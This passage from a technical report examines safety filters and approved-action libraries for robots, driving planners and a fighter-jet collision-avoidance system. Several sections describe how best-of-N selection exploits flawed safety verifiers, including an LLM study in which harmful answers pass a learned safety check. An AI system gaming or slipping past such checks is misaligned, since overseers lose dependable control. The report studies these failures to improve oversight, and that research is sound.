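In the other experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, and any lean of more than 9 degrees counted as unsafe. The trusted policy came from a conventional controller. When the agent could only push left or right, it learned to balance the pole for the full 500 steps, while most of the comparison methods failed or were unstable. Among agents that lasted all 500 steps, those trained with this method let the pole lean least. These agents chose actions without a filter, so the angles reflect what they had learned.

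The method worked poorly in the two most restricted versions of the task, where its model of the trusted policy was inaccurate. The agents were cautious and earned low scores, while some competing methods did better by trying actions outside their data. Lim and colleagues also assume without proof that the trusted policy stays within the safe states, and acknowledge that it may occasionally leave them in practice.

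## Experiments with safety checks that can be wrong

Most of the filters in the training experiments used safe sets that engineers had calculated from a model of the system. For many robots, nobody has a good enough model, so engineers train a neural network to predict which actions are safe. The network can be wrong, so a projected action can pass the check and still be dangerous.

A safety check can be wrong because the network puts the boundary between safe and unsafe actions in the wrong place, or because the check leaves out a hazard. An optimizer that compares many actions can make both problems worse, since it may pick the few that the check passes by mistake.

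### A safety layer learned from random actions

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a small neural network to predict how an action would change a safety signal, such as a ball's position relative to a wall. If *c*(*s*) is the signal in the current state, the prediction for the next state is

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)\cdot a,$$

where the network's output *g*(*s*) gives the effect of each part of the action. If the signal must not exceed *C*, the closest action to the proposal *p* that passes is

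$$a = p - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)\cdot p - C}{\|g(s)\|^2}\right).$$

The formula has the same form as the one for a control barrier function, but its coefficients come from data.

Suppose a ball is at 0.85 and must stay below 0.9, and the network predicts that each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1. A proposed velocity of 1 would take it to 0.95, so the formula reduces the velocity to 0.5. But the ball still ends up at 0.95 if each unit really moves it by 0.2, and at 1.05 if each unit moves it by 0.4.

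In the experiments the walls were at 0 and 1, but Dalal and colleagues set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9. They did this mainly because a moving object can't stop instantly, but the 0.1 gap also absorbs some prediction errors. In the example, it would absorb the smaller error but not the larger one.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks: moving a ball along a line or inside a cube, and steering a spaceship through a corridor or around an arena. There were no violations in any of the ten training runs per task. When they instead penalized the agent for going near a wall, violations ended a significant share of episodes. The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions on each task. Those episodes could end in violations, and they are not included in the count of zero.

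The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. This caused no trouble in these tasks, even near corners, but in a narrow gap a correction away from one wall could push an object into another wall.

Later tests of the method had mixed results. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a safety layer failed to reduce violations during training because its linear prediction was inaccurate for robots with highly nonlinear motion, which made the safety boundary wrong. But in *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, methods with a safety layer reduced violations more than several alternatives. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), an agent with a safety layer needed much more data than controllers that started with an approximate model, though it eventually satisfied the limits about as well.

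### Learned boundaries for more complex robots

Many newer filters work from camera images. One network compresses the image into a latent representation, a list of numbers meant to keep the important information. A critic then uses this list to estimate how close an action will bring the robot to failure.

The learned critic in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* also takes a written rule as input, such as "avoid the wine bottle". If a proposal fails the critic's check, the filter rounds it to a finite set by generating 100 random variations and executing the closest one that passes. For block stacking, the set also includes 100 actions from a policy trained only for safety.

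The table shows results for moving a block and wiping a table, with 50 scenes for each task. In one version, the filter received the exact positions of all objects instead of images.

| Measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
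| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions but left many, and the robot did much less of its work. Collisions occurred in almost half the scenes even with exact positions, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. Some may have come from a wrong boundary, and others from a failure to find a safe action between two nearby obstacles. With cameras, the filter often could not distinguish contact between the arm and an obstacle from overlap in the image.

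The boundary also became less reliable for unfamiliar objects. In a separate test, the robot headed straight for the object it was supposed to avoid. While moving a block, it hit familiar objects in 26% of runs and unfamiliar ones, such as a moka pot, in 52%.

The researchers also tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text, could recognize failures. The best of eleven models missed 44% of the failures, and two missed all of them. Stronger models have come out since.

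A learned boundary can work much better than this. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a critic *Q* to estimate the worst violation that would follow an action even if the robot then did everything possible to avoid harm. A second network replaces each proposal *p* with an action *a*, and its training minimizes

$$\|a-p\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q(s,a)+\delta\big),$$

where δ is a safety margin and λ sets how much passing the check matters. This network approximates a projection without searching through actions at every step.

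They tested the filter on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. While the robot was walking, 99.95% of 4,096 runs were safe, compared with 80.4% without the filter, and the robot kept 97% of its reward. When each run began with a push, 85.5% were safe, compared with 21.5% without it. About 600 runs with the filter still had violations, some of which may have been unavoidable.

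A simpler, hand-built filter was almost as safe, with 99.95% of runs safe while walking and 84.5% after a push. Its most cautious setting kept only 86% of the reward while walking, though it kept more than the learned filter after a push. So the learned filter's main advantage was that it kept more of the reward while walking. The learned filter had an easier perception problem than the filters with cameras, because it received precise distances to the boundary of a region with a simple shape.

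### Hazards the check leaves out

Changing a safety check's threshold can't help when the check can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that compression can give physically different states the same representation. Any threshold then either rejects an action in both states or allows it in both.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests safety filters with a ball that must not touch a wall or a block. The researchers used pairs of scenes to check whether representations kept the information about the block. A filter using the planner's representation could not tell the scenes apart in any pair. A representation trained for safety kept the information, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions as the first filter.

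A safety check can be wrong because the robot's sensors don't capture the relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines the usual assumption that the representation contains everything relevant to safety. For example, an ordinary camera may not show whether a pan is hot, and a better critic can't recover information missing from the image.

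A check can also miss a hazard because its designers left that hazard out. The language-conditioned filter in the block-stacking task was designed only to make the robot grasp blocks in the right order. With four blocks and cameras, the robot got the order right in 64% of runs but never completed the stack, partly because its arm knocked into blocks it had already placed. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues did not count the humanoid's falls as unsafe, and did not measure impact forces or injuries to people.

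In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a learned model ranks up to 16 candidate actions by expected progress and risk. A shield then applies eight fixed safety rules, including ones for joint limits, mapped obstacles and stopping distance. The model can't override the shield, so errors in its predictions never allow an action that breaks these rules.

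The researchers, who work for a robotics company, limit this guarantee to hazards in the shield's model. It does not cover a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps in after the check. They ran 600 simulated episodes for each version of the system:

| Version | Task success | Collisions | Actions rejected | Fallback used |
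|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 16% | 11% |
| Shield with learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 14% | 8% |
| Shield with random choice | 31% | 7% | 15% | 12% |

The shield prevented more collisions than the learned ranking did, but some collisions remained even with both, so passing the shield was not enough to make the robot safe. Under the same shield, choosing actions at random led to more collisions than using the learned ranking, so how a system chooses among permitted actions can also affect safety. Zhong and colleagues don't say what caused the remaining collisions, so we can't tell from the experiment how many came from hazards outside the shield's model.

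### Selection that finds the check's errors

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about selection by varying how many actions a flawed check compared. They used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed *N* short movements, and a verifier simulated each one. Each movement's score gave equal weight to safety and task progress. The robot executed the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeated.

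The researchers put known errors into the verifier and left the robot and its surroundings unchanged. In one version, they added random errors, typically 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each of 60 simulated tasks ten times per setting, with *N* between 1 and 75. In the table, safe completion means finishing the task without a violation.

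| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, the flawed verifiers were slightly better than none, but they lost much of the safety benefit. In some groups of tasks, comparing more candidates made things worse. When the simulated arm was too strong, increasing *N* from 30 to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18% in the hardest human–robot interaction tasks. Khattar and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held when they analyzed 18 runs per task instead of 10.

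Unsafe choices in these experiments are of two kinds. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts a violation, but the expected task progress outweighs it. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

Safety-first selection discards every candidate with a predicted violation before comparing task scores. This prevents it from choosing actions that the safety check flagged, but not dangerous actions that passed by mistake. All candidates that pass have the same safety score, so weighted selection also ranks them by task progress alone. If it picks a dangerous action that passed by mistake, safety-first selection picks the same one.

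To measure the effect of more candidates, the researchers saved 75 candidates at each decision in 400 runs with wrong object positions, then applied safety-first selection to the first *N*. This selection led to missed unsafe choices at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75. The runs included at most 16,000 decisions, so the rate with 75 candidates was at least 1%. In separate runs with weighted selection, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

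More candidates also made it less likely that the system would find no action to execute:

| Candidates | Decisions where none passed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 30 | 3 |
| 50 or 75 | 0 |

Khattar and colleagues left these decisions out of their counts of missed unsafe choices. Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may therefore come from situations where the system would have done nothing with five candidates, but with 75 it found one that passed.

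A fallible check has more chances to pass a dangerous action when it screens more candidates. Suppose every available action is dangerous and the check wrongly passes 5% of them, independently of each other. With five candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 75 candidates, it is 98%. A larger action library has the same problem if it relies on a learned check.

Language models can fail in the same way. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate many answers, discard those that fail a learned safety check and return the highest-scoring answer that remains. If the harmful answers that pass the check tend to score highest, generating more answers makes the system more likely to return a harmful one.

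A check's accuracy on ordinary actions can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the actions an optimizer selects. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes this point and notes that the field has no shared benchmark for how easily a search can exploit a verifier.

### Margins, softer selection and calibration

A safety margin helps when errors are small and the check accounts for the hazard. Zhang and colleagues' filter enforced the boundary only when the weight λ was large enough. When they cut λ to a quarter of its usual maximum, safety fell from 100% to 95% in a simulated driving task and to almost zero in a simple task that rewarded leaving the safe region. At half the usual maximum, more than 99% of runs were safe in both tasks.

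Another experiment replaced the filter network with a direct search that chose the closest passing action from 1,025 samples. In the driving task, safety fell from 100% to 97%, possibly because the closest passing action is often at the boundary, where small errors matter most.

Another approach is to be more cautious where the model is unreliable. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained several models of a system's motion and took disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Their filter avoids predicted failures and uncertain regions. As the agent collects more data, the models become reliable over a larger area and the filter becomes less restrictive.

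On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot, this method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods. The cart-pole agent failed at most once per training run. An agent without safety restrictions earned more reward on both tasks. The method also offers little protection where all the models make the same mistake.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts its caution while the robot is operating. The filter compares its earlier predictions with the robot's later observations and uses the errors to set a range of possible states. It then assumes the most dangerous state in that range.

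Khattar and colleagues tried to reduce selection pressure by choosing at random among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. With the best setting for each type of error, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong, and from 9.8% to 8.2% when object positions were wrong. Safe completion also rose in all three cases, but each type of error needed a different setting, which a designer may not know in advance.

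They also tuned the weights on safety and task progress for the best average result under a perfect simulation. This lowered violations slightly when the arm was too strong but raised them from 3.2% to 5.1% when it was too weak. With wrong object positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, probably because the predicted violations were too unreliable to be useful, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

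Zhong and colleagues used calibration in a different sense, to make predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model predicts a 10% risk for many actions, about 10% of them should lead to a collision. Training for calibration cut the average mismatch from 0.14 to 0.04, but the share of collisions the model missed fell only from 16% to 14%, which is within the variation between runs. Calibration makes it easier to choose a sensible threshold, but it doesn't give the model new information about hazards. The predicted probabilities may also stop matching observed frequencies in a new building or different lighting.

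### When no action passes

A robot that refuses to act when every action fails the check needs a safe way to stop. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether the robot could stop safely at the 268 decisions where none of five candidates passed. Instead of refusing to act, the language-conditioned filter uses the average action of its safety policy, which may also fail the check.

Zhong and colleagues' system first tries to brake. If that fails, it backs up to an earlier position, then generates more candidates, and finally asks a person to take over. Generating more candidates is reasonable if the shield is reliable, but otherwise it gives a dangerous action more chances to pass.

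Zhang and colleagues designed their filter to move towards the least harmful action when none is safe. Let *a*\* be the action with the lowest predicted harm and *D* the largest distance between any two actions. If every action fails the check and the filter network finds the exact minimum of its training formula, then its action *a* satisfies

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a^*) \le \frac{\|a^*-p\|^2-\|a-p\|^2}{\lambda} \le \frac{D^2}{\lambda}.$$

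For a single setting between −1 and 1, *D* is 2, so a λ of 400 keeps the predicted harm within 0.01 of the minimum. The real harm may be higher if the critic is wrong.

In the humanoid runs where every tested method failed, the robot's body entered the protected region about 40% less deeply on average with this filter than without one. The hand-built filters were only slightly worse. The humanoid learned to respond to a strong push by giving up its balance and falling away from the region. If such a robot could use only approved human actions, its library would need to include safe ways to fall.

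## Driving planners that choose among recorded human manoeuvres

Research on self-driving cars has produced the closest working counterpart to a library of human behavior. Some driving planners consider only manoeuvres recorded from human drivers. They store each manoeuvre as a trajectory, a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. In every new scene, the planner scores the trajectories in its library and follows the best one. Nobody vetted the manoeuvres in these libraries.

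### From recordings to a library

Recordings contain many nearly identical trajectories, so engineers usually group them with K-means clustering. The program picks a set number of trajectories as starting centers and assigns every trajectory to its nearest center. It then moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The final centers become the library, which often has 8,192 entries.

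A neural network scores the entries. Much of the later work follows Hydra-MDP, a 2024 planner that won a driving competition. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Hydra-MDP's network as learning from two sources. The first is the human driver in each recording, so entries close to that driver's trajectory should score well. The second is a program that grades entries by fixed rules for safety, progress and comfort. The program can use the recorded movements of all the other traffic, but the network has to predict the grades from the car's own sensors.

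### Two benchmarks

NAVSIM tests planners on scenes recorded in real traffic. The planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulator then moves the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The main test has 12,146 scenes, and each gets a score called PDMS:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

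NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the road. EP measures progress, TTC whether the car kept enough time before a possible collision, and C comfort. A zero for NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. A car that makes only 80% of the possible progress but gets full marks on everything else scores 11/12, or 91.7 out of 100. The human drivers' own trajectories average 94.8, and nearly all the points they lose are for progress.

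A second version of the benchmark, NAVSIM v2, also scores behaviour such as obeying traffic lights and keeping in lane. Its overall score is called EPDMS. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Even within NAVSIM v2, a correction to the official scoring program raised one planner's score from 86.7 to 90.1.

There is another reason to be cautious about small differences in NAVSIM scores. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place. The planner still received its own speed, acceleration and route command, but no information about current traffic. It scored 91.1 PDMS, compared with 93.7 with cameras. Much of the score evidently comes from information about the road and four seconds of defensive driving.

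Removing the cameras reduced performance far more on Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator. Its 220 routes cover 44 kinds of situation, such as merging and giving way. The planner drives continuously, and its actions affect what it sees next. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, and the success rate counts routes completed in time without any violation. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, advise comparing planners only within one type of test, because tests with and without reacting traffic support different claims.

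### Selecting instead of rounding

Most of these planners use a score to choose among the permitted entries, as in action masking. They never make a free proposal that could be rounded, so their results can't show how much danger rounding removes from an optimizer's plan. The results do show how many entries a library of human behavior needs and how well those entries work outside the scenes they came from.

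*Auto-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rounding. Its network takes the scene as input and predicts a numerical representation of the driver's next four seconds. The program then searches 110,335 recorded trajectories for those with the most similar representations. Taking the nearest trajectory gave 87.6 PDMS. Scoring the nearest 200 raised this to 91.1, and scoring 300 raised it to 91.3. The Wolpertinger agent showed a similar pattern on its recommendation task.

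The result is encouraging for rounding, since the nearest entry alone did fairly well. But the proposal was a forecast of what a human driver would do, so it was probably already close to ordinary driving. An optimizer that had found a strange way to score well would be a much harder test.

Yang and colleagues also trained a check that discards trajectories likely to leave the road. If it rejects all 300 candidates, the planner takes the highest-scoring one anyway. That may be reasonable on a benchmark, where the planner has to return a trajectory, but in a real car it would disable the check whenever every candidate looks dangerous.

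### Larger libraries

Sun and colleagues measured how the size of the library affects performance. They trained Hydra-MDP with libraries of increasing size and tested it on NAVSIM v2:

| Entries | EPDMS | Memory used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85.02 | 9.5 GB |
| 2,048 | 85.80 | 11.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 86.33 | 15.5 GB |
| 8,192 | 86.78 | 23.3 GB |
| 16,384 | 87.35 | 38.9 GB |
| 32,768 | – | more than the 48 GB available |

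Each doubling of the number of entries added between 0.45 and 0.78 points. The last doubling added more than the one before it, so the score had not leveled off when the memory ran out. Still, using 16 times as many entries raised the score by only 2.33 points, which fits how slowly the covering radius shrinks when each entry has many settings.

Sun and colleagues split each trajectory into a path and a speed profile to get a much denser library without storing every trajectory. The path gives the route as points one meter apart, up to 50 meters ahead. The speed profile gives the average speed in each of the next eight half-seconds. They clustered the two separately, into 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles, and allowed every combination, which gives 262,144 trajectories from 1,280 stored parts.

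Reconstructing a trajectory from a path and a speed profile is simple. If the profile begins with 4, 6 and 8 m/s, the car covers 2, 3 and 4 meters in the first three half-seconds, so its positions are 2, 5 and 9 meters along the chosen path.

Scoring every combination of path and speed profile would take too long, so the planner first scores the two separately. It keeps the best 128 paths and 64 profiles, cuts these to 20 of each, and scores only the resulting 400 trajectories in detail. A good manoeuvre can be dropped early if its path or speed profile scores poorly on its own.

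The planner reached 92.0 PDMS on the first version of NAVSIM and 90.1 EPDMS on the second. Density helped here too, since EPDMS fell to 89.2 with half as many paths, 89.5 with half as many speed profiles, and 88.7 with both halved.

### How much of a manoeuvre is still human

K-means already weakens the link to human driving, because each center is an average and may match no trajectory that anybody drove. The average is probably very close to its group's members when there are thousands of groups, but with few groups it could be a bad mixture of different manoeuvres. For example, if half the drivers in a group passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average would run straight into it. Yang and colleagues avoid this by storing recorded trajectories instead of averages.

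Both kinds of library store trajectories without the scenes in which they were driven. If a driver crosses a junction at 50 km/h on a green light, the entry shows a straight line at constant speed but not the light. Guan and colleagues describe a logged trajectory as one driver's response to one history of interactions. Like an approval, the trajectory applies at best to the state in which it occurred.

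One of Yang and colleagues' tests shows how much the scene matters. They replaced the network's prediction with a fixed, typical trajectory, so the planner always chose among the same 300 recordings of human driving. The scorer and the road check still worked, but PDMS fell from 91.3 to 52.6, the collision-avoidance score from 98.4 to 83.1, and the score for staying on the road from 98.3 to 85.3.

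Recombination goes further, because it creates manoeuvres that nobody drove. Yang and colleagues took their 110,335 trajectories from NAVSIM's training data. If Sun and colleagues used a similar number, at most 42% of their 262,144 combinations could match a recorded drive, since each recording has one path and one speed profile. The true share is probably far lower, because many recordings show a car going straight ahead at a steady speed and would match the same few combinations.

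Some of the new combinations are physically impossible. A car taking a curve of 10-meter radius at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 22.5 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tires can hold. Sun and colleagues recognize that sharp turns are incompatible with high speeds, and rely on the detailed scoring to reject such pairs. In one version of the planner, having the network process the scene again after joining path and speed raised EPDMS from 87.7 to 89.9. In the final version, where the network already used image features sampled along each path, the same step added only 0.2.

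A designer could remove the impossible combinations of path and speed in advance, because sideways acceleration depends only on those two. This would not remove combinations that are possible but wrong for the place, such as an ordinary path past a school gate at main-road speed.

Recombination can also make a library safer. If no recorded driver braked hard halfway through a certain left turn, a library limited to intact recordings has no manoeuvre for braking hard there to avoid a pedestrian. Joining the turn to a braking profile gives the planner that option.

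The split makes vetting awkward, though. A person who spent one minute on each of the 1,280 parts could review them all in about 21 hours, but would not have approved any of the 262,144 combinations.

### The 70% success rate

On Bench2Drive, Sun and colleagues' planner had a driving score of 89.15 and succeeded on 70% of the 220 routes, failing on 66. Its score and success rate were the best in their comparison, though it succeeded on only two more routes than the runner-up. It did worst at giving way, where it succeeded half the time, compared with 66% at merging and 75% at emergency braking.

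The library behind this failure rate probably contains no human driving. Sun and colleagues built a separate library for Bench2Drive, presumably from the benchmark's training data. Löwens and colleagues note that a "privileged expert" collected those data. This is a program that drives in the simulator using information a car's sensors would not provide. The result supports the more general point that manoeuvres from a competent driver do not ensure competent driving when another system decides when to use them. The test with the fixed set of 300 is better evidence about human recordings.

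The failures may also be due more to the scoring than to the library. On Bench2Drive, the network learned only to imitate the expert, without the rule-based grades it had on NAVSIM. In any of the 66 failures, the library could have held a suitable entry that the network didn't choose.

There too, the car carries out only the beginning of each entry. After the planner chooses a three-second trajectory, the controller steers towards a single point on its path, 7.5 meters ahead when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and uses only the first speed in the profile. Then the planner chooses again. The car therefore drives the beginnings of different manoeuvres in sequence, and approving the complete entries would not cover that sequence. For example, a recorded swerve around a parked van includes the return to the lane, but the planner can leave that part out.

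### Does a fixed library cost performance?

A planner that generates its own trajectories can fit them to the scene, so a fixed library ought to be at a disadvantage. The cleanest comparison comes from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion*. Their planner, CdDrive, starts from a library of 256 human-derived trajectories. It adds random noise to each one and trains a network to remove the noise in a way that suits the scene, which produces 256 adjusted copies. The same scoring method then chooses from the originals, the copies or both:

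| Candidates | Number | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Library only | 256 | 87.4 |
| Library only | 512 | 87.4 |
| Adjusted copies only | 256 | 88.6 |
| Adjusted copies only | 512 | 88.4 |
| Library and adjusted copies | 512 | 89.2 |

The planner scored 1.8 points lower with the library alone than with the mixed set. It also did worse with the adjusted copies alone, which Wu and colleagues attribute to over-correction, in which the network changes a trajectory that was already good for a routine scene. The planner can avoid that mistake when the unaltered original is also available.

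Doubling the library made no difference here, unlike in Sun and colleagues' study. The two studies used different planners and versions of the benchmark, and libraries of very different sizes, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that more entries help only if the scorer can rank them accurately.

A larger library may reduce the loss from restricting a planner to recorded manoeuvres. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving*, Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave their planner a library of 8,192 entries, then let it also consider three trajectories of its own. This raised PDMS by 0.54 without retraining, which is a small gain, but from only three added candidates.

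A good deal of the performance that library planners lose seems to come from choosing badly among the entries. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSuprim*, ranked candidates by predicted score and then checked how well the best of the top few would really have done:

| Candidates considered | PDMS of the best one |
|---|---|
| Top 1 (the planner's choice) | 91.9 |
| Top 4 | 94.5 |
| Top 16 | 96.1 |
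| Top 256 | 98.7 |

The planner's choice fell 8.1 points short of a perfect score. Better selection from the top 256 trajectories could have recovered 6.8 of those points, and a better set of trajectories could add at most the remaining 1.3. These figures somewhat overstate the library's quality, because they depend on choosing the best trajectory after seeing how the traffic moved, which no planner can do on the road.

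DriveSuprim tries to close the gap by selecting a trajectory in two stages. The first cuts 8,192 trajectories to 256, and the second scores only those. Most trajectories in a full library are obviously wrong for a given scene, so a network trained on all of them mainly learns to reject easy cases. Training the second stage on the remaining 256 forces it to learn finer differences. Making the scoring network deeper did not help, but narrowing the candidates raised EPDMS from 85.6 to 86.4.

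Yao and colleagues also found that only 8% of the human trajectories turn by more than 30 degrees. To compensate, they added training images shifted sideways to imitate a car facing another way, and paired them with rotated trajectories. DriveSuprim still scored 71.6 in left turns and 79.7 in right turns, against 88.1 when driving nearly straight. People spend much less time turning sharply than going forward, so any library or scorer built from their driving will have fewer examples of sharp turns.

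Using a fixed library, DriveSuprim reached 93.5 PDMS with its largest image network and 89.9 with a small one. This 3.6-point difference is larger than any loss in score from using a fixed library in the direct comparisons, so rankings of planners with different image networks are hard to interpret. Among planners with the same small network, Sun and colleagues' planner scored 92.0, slightly ahead of two that generate or refine their own trajectories, iPad at 91.7 and DiffusionDriveV2 at 91.2.

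By November 2026, free generation was ahead on NAVSIM. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveSTA, which generates 64 trajectories for each scene, refines them and picks one. It scored 95.1 PDMS, and 95.6 with simulated scenes added to its training. In the paper's comparison on NAVSIM v2, Sun and colleagues' planner scored 90.1 and the leading planner, WA-JEPA, scored 91.7. The planners also differ in training data and image networks, so the fixed library may account for only part of these gaps.

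Generating trajectories freely did not ensure that DriveSTA chose the best one. The best of its 64 trajectories would have scored about 99.8 on average, roughly 5 points more than the one it picked. High scores on four-second plans did not fully carry over to continuous driving. In HUGSIM, a simulator where each action changes the next view, the version that scored 95.6 completed 56% of the route on average.

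In the direct comparisons, using a fixed library lowered the planner's score by between about half a point and two points. Given how well a planner can score without seeing the traffic, that loss may be acceptable to a designer who wants people to review the library. If the planner adds even three trajectories of its own, the car can do something no reviewer has seen.

### Human manoeuvres chosen for a score

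A planner can select from a library of human manoeuvres without choosing as people do. On NAVSIM, Sun and colleagues' planner combines its predicted grades using the benchmark's weights, so it selects the manoeuvre with the highest predicted score on the test. Anything the test leaves out has no effect on this final choice.

The effect is visible in the progress scores, where the human drivers got 87.5 and DriveSuprim, choosing only from its fixed library, got 91.3. Its collision-avoidance score was 98.6, against the drivers' 100. It used human-derived manoeuvres to drive more assertively than the humans had, and it hit things slightly more often. DriveSTA's total score of 95.6 is above the human 94.8 because it also made more progress than the drivers. Its collision-avoidance score was 99.3, so the higher total doesn't mean that it drove more safely.

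Rao and colleagues' training data also suggest this. Their program altered each human trajectory in many small ways and graded the results. In 55% of the scenes where it found suitable alternatives, at least one of them outscored the human. When the human scored below 95, the lost points almost always came from progress alone. Some of those drivers may just have been slow, but others may have had reasons the grades don't cover, such as letting a hesitant cyclist go first.

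Clustering discards information that could be useful, because each center stands for a group of recordings and the library doesn't include the group's size. A planner that also estimated how often people choose each entry in similar scenes could work as a quantilizer. It would make somewhat less progress and probably have a somewhat lower PDMS, but it would provide some protection against harms that the grades leave out.

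## Deployed systems limited to approved actions

Researchers tested the driving planners in simulators and on recorded traffic. Deployed systems face situations that nobody chose for a test, but they rarely have a comparison group, so it is harder to tell what a restriction achieved. Useful records exist for a safety system on fighter jets, an email program, a chatbot and a social network, though each system uses only part of the rounding scheme.

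### A library with one manoeuvre

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in the fall of 2014. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the jet's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says in *Auto GCAS* that the pull is 5 g and begins at the last instant. The pilot can override the system.

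The pilot has the role of the optimizer, and the library contains a single manoeuvre. This is action replacement rather than projection, because the system doesn't look for the safe manoeuvre closest to what the pilot was doing. It preserves performance by avoiding unnecessary interventions. Air Combat Command's requirements include activating the system only when a ground collision would otherwise follow.

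To find the last safe moment, the system has to predict how much height the recovery will use. A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose the wings are already level and the jet is diving at an angle γ with a constant speed *v*. A pull of *n* times gravity turns its path upward at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the height lost until the jet is level gives

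$$\text{height lost} = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n - \cos\gamma}{n - 1}.$$

At 200 m/s, a jet pulling out at 5 g loses 134 m of height from a 30-degree dive and 480 m from a 60-degree dive. It loses more if it has to roll upright first, because in the steeper dive it descends 173 m during each second of the roll.

In two cases over a test range in Nevada, pilots lost consciousness from high g-forces, and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (790 and 1,220 m). The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

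The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both figures appear to date from around 2019 or 2020, so the totals are probably higher now.

These counts are more convincing because the system waits until the last instant to act. If its prediction was right and the pilot did nothing, the jet would have crashed. But an F-16 can pull up to 9 g, which would cut the height lost in recovering from the 60-degree dive to 247 m. So an alert pilot, or one who woke up a moment later, might still have pulled out of some of the dives counted as saves.

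The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Checking that figure would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent. Even 12 saves with no failures would be compatible with a true rate of 78%, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

Auto GCAS can also fail when the pilot most needs help. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure that began 11 seconds after takeoff. Essential systems started to fail within 30 seconds, including the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS. The accident shows that a safety filter can fail at the same time as the instruments a pilot would need to fly without it, though it isn't evidence against the manoeuvre itself.

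### Smart Reply

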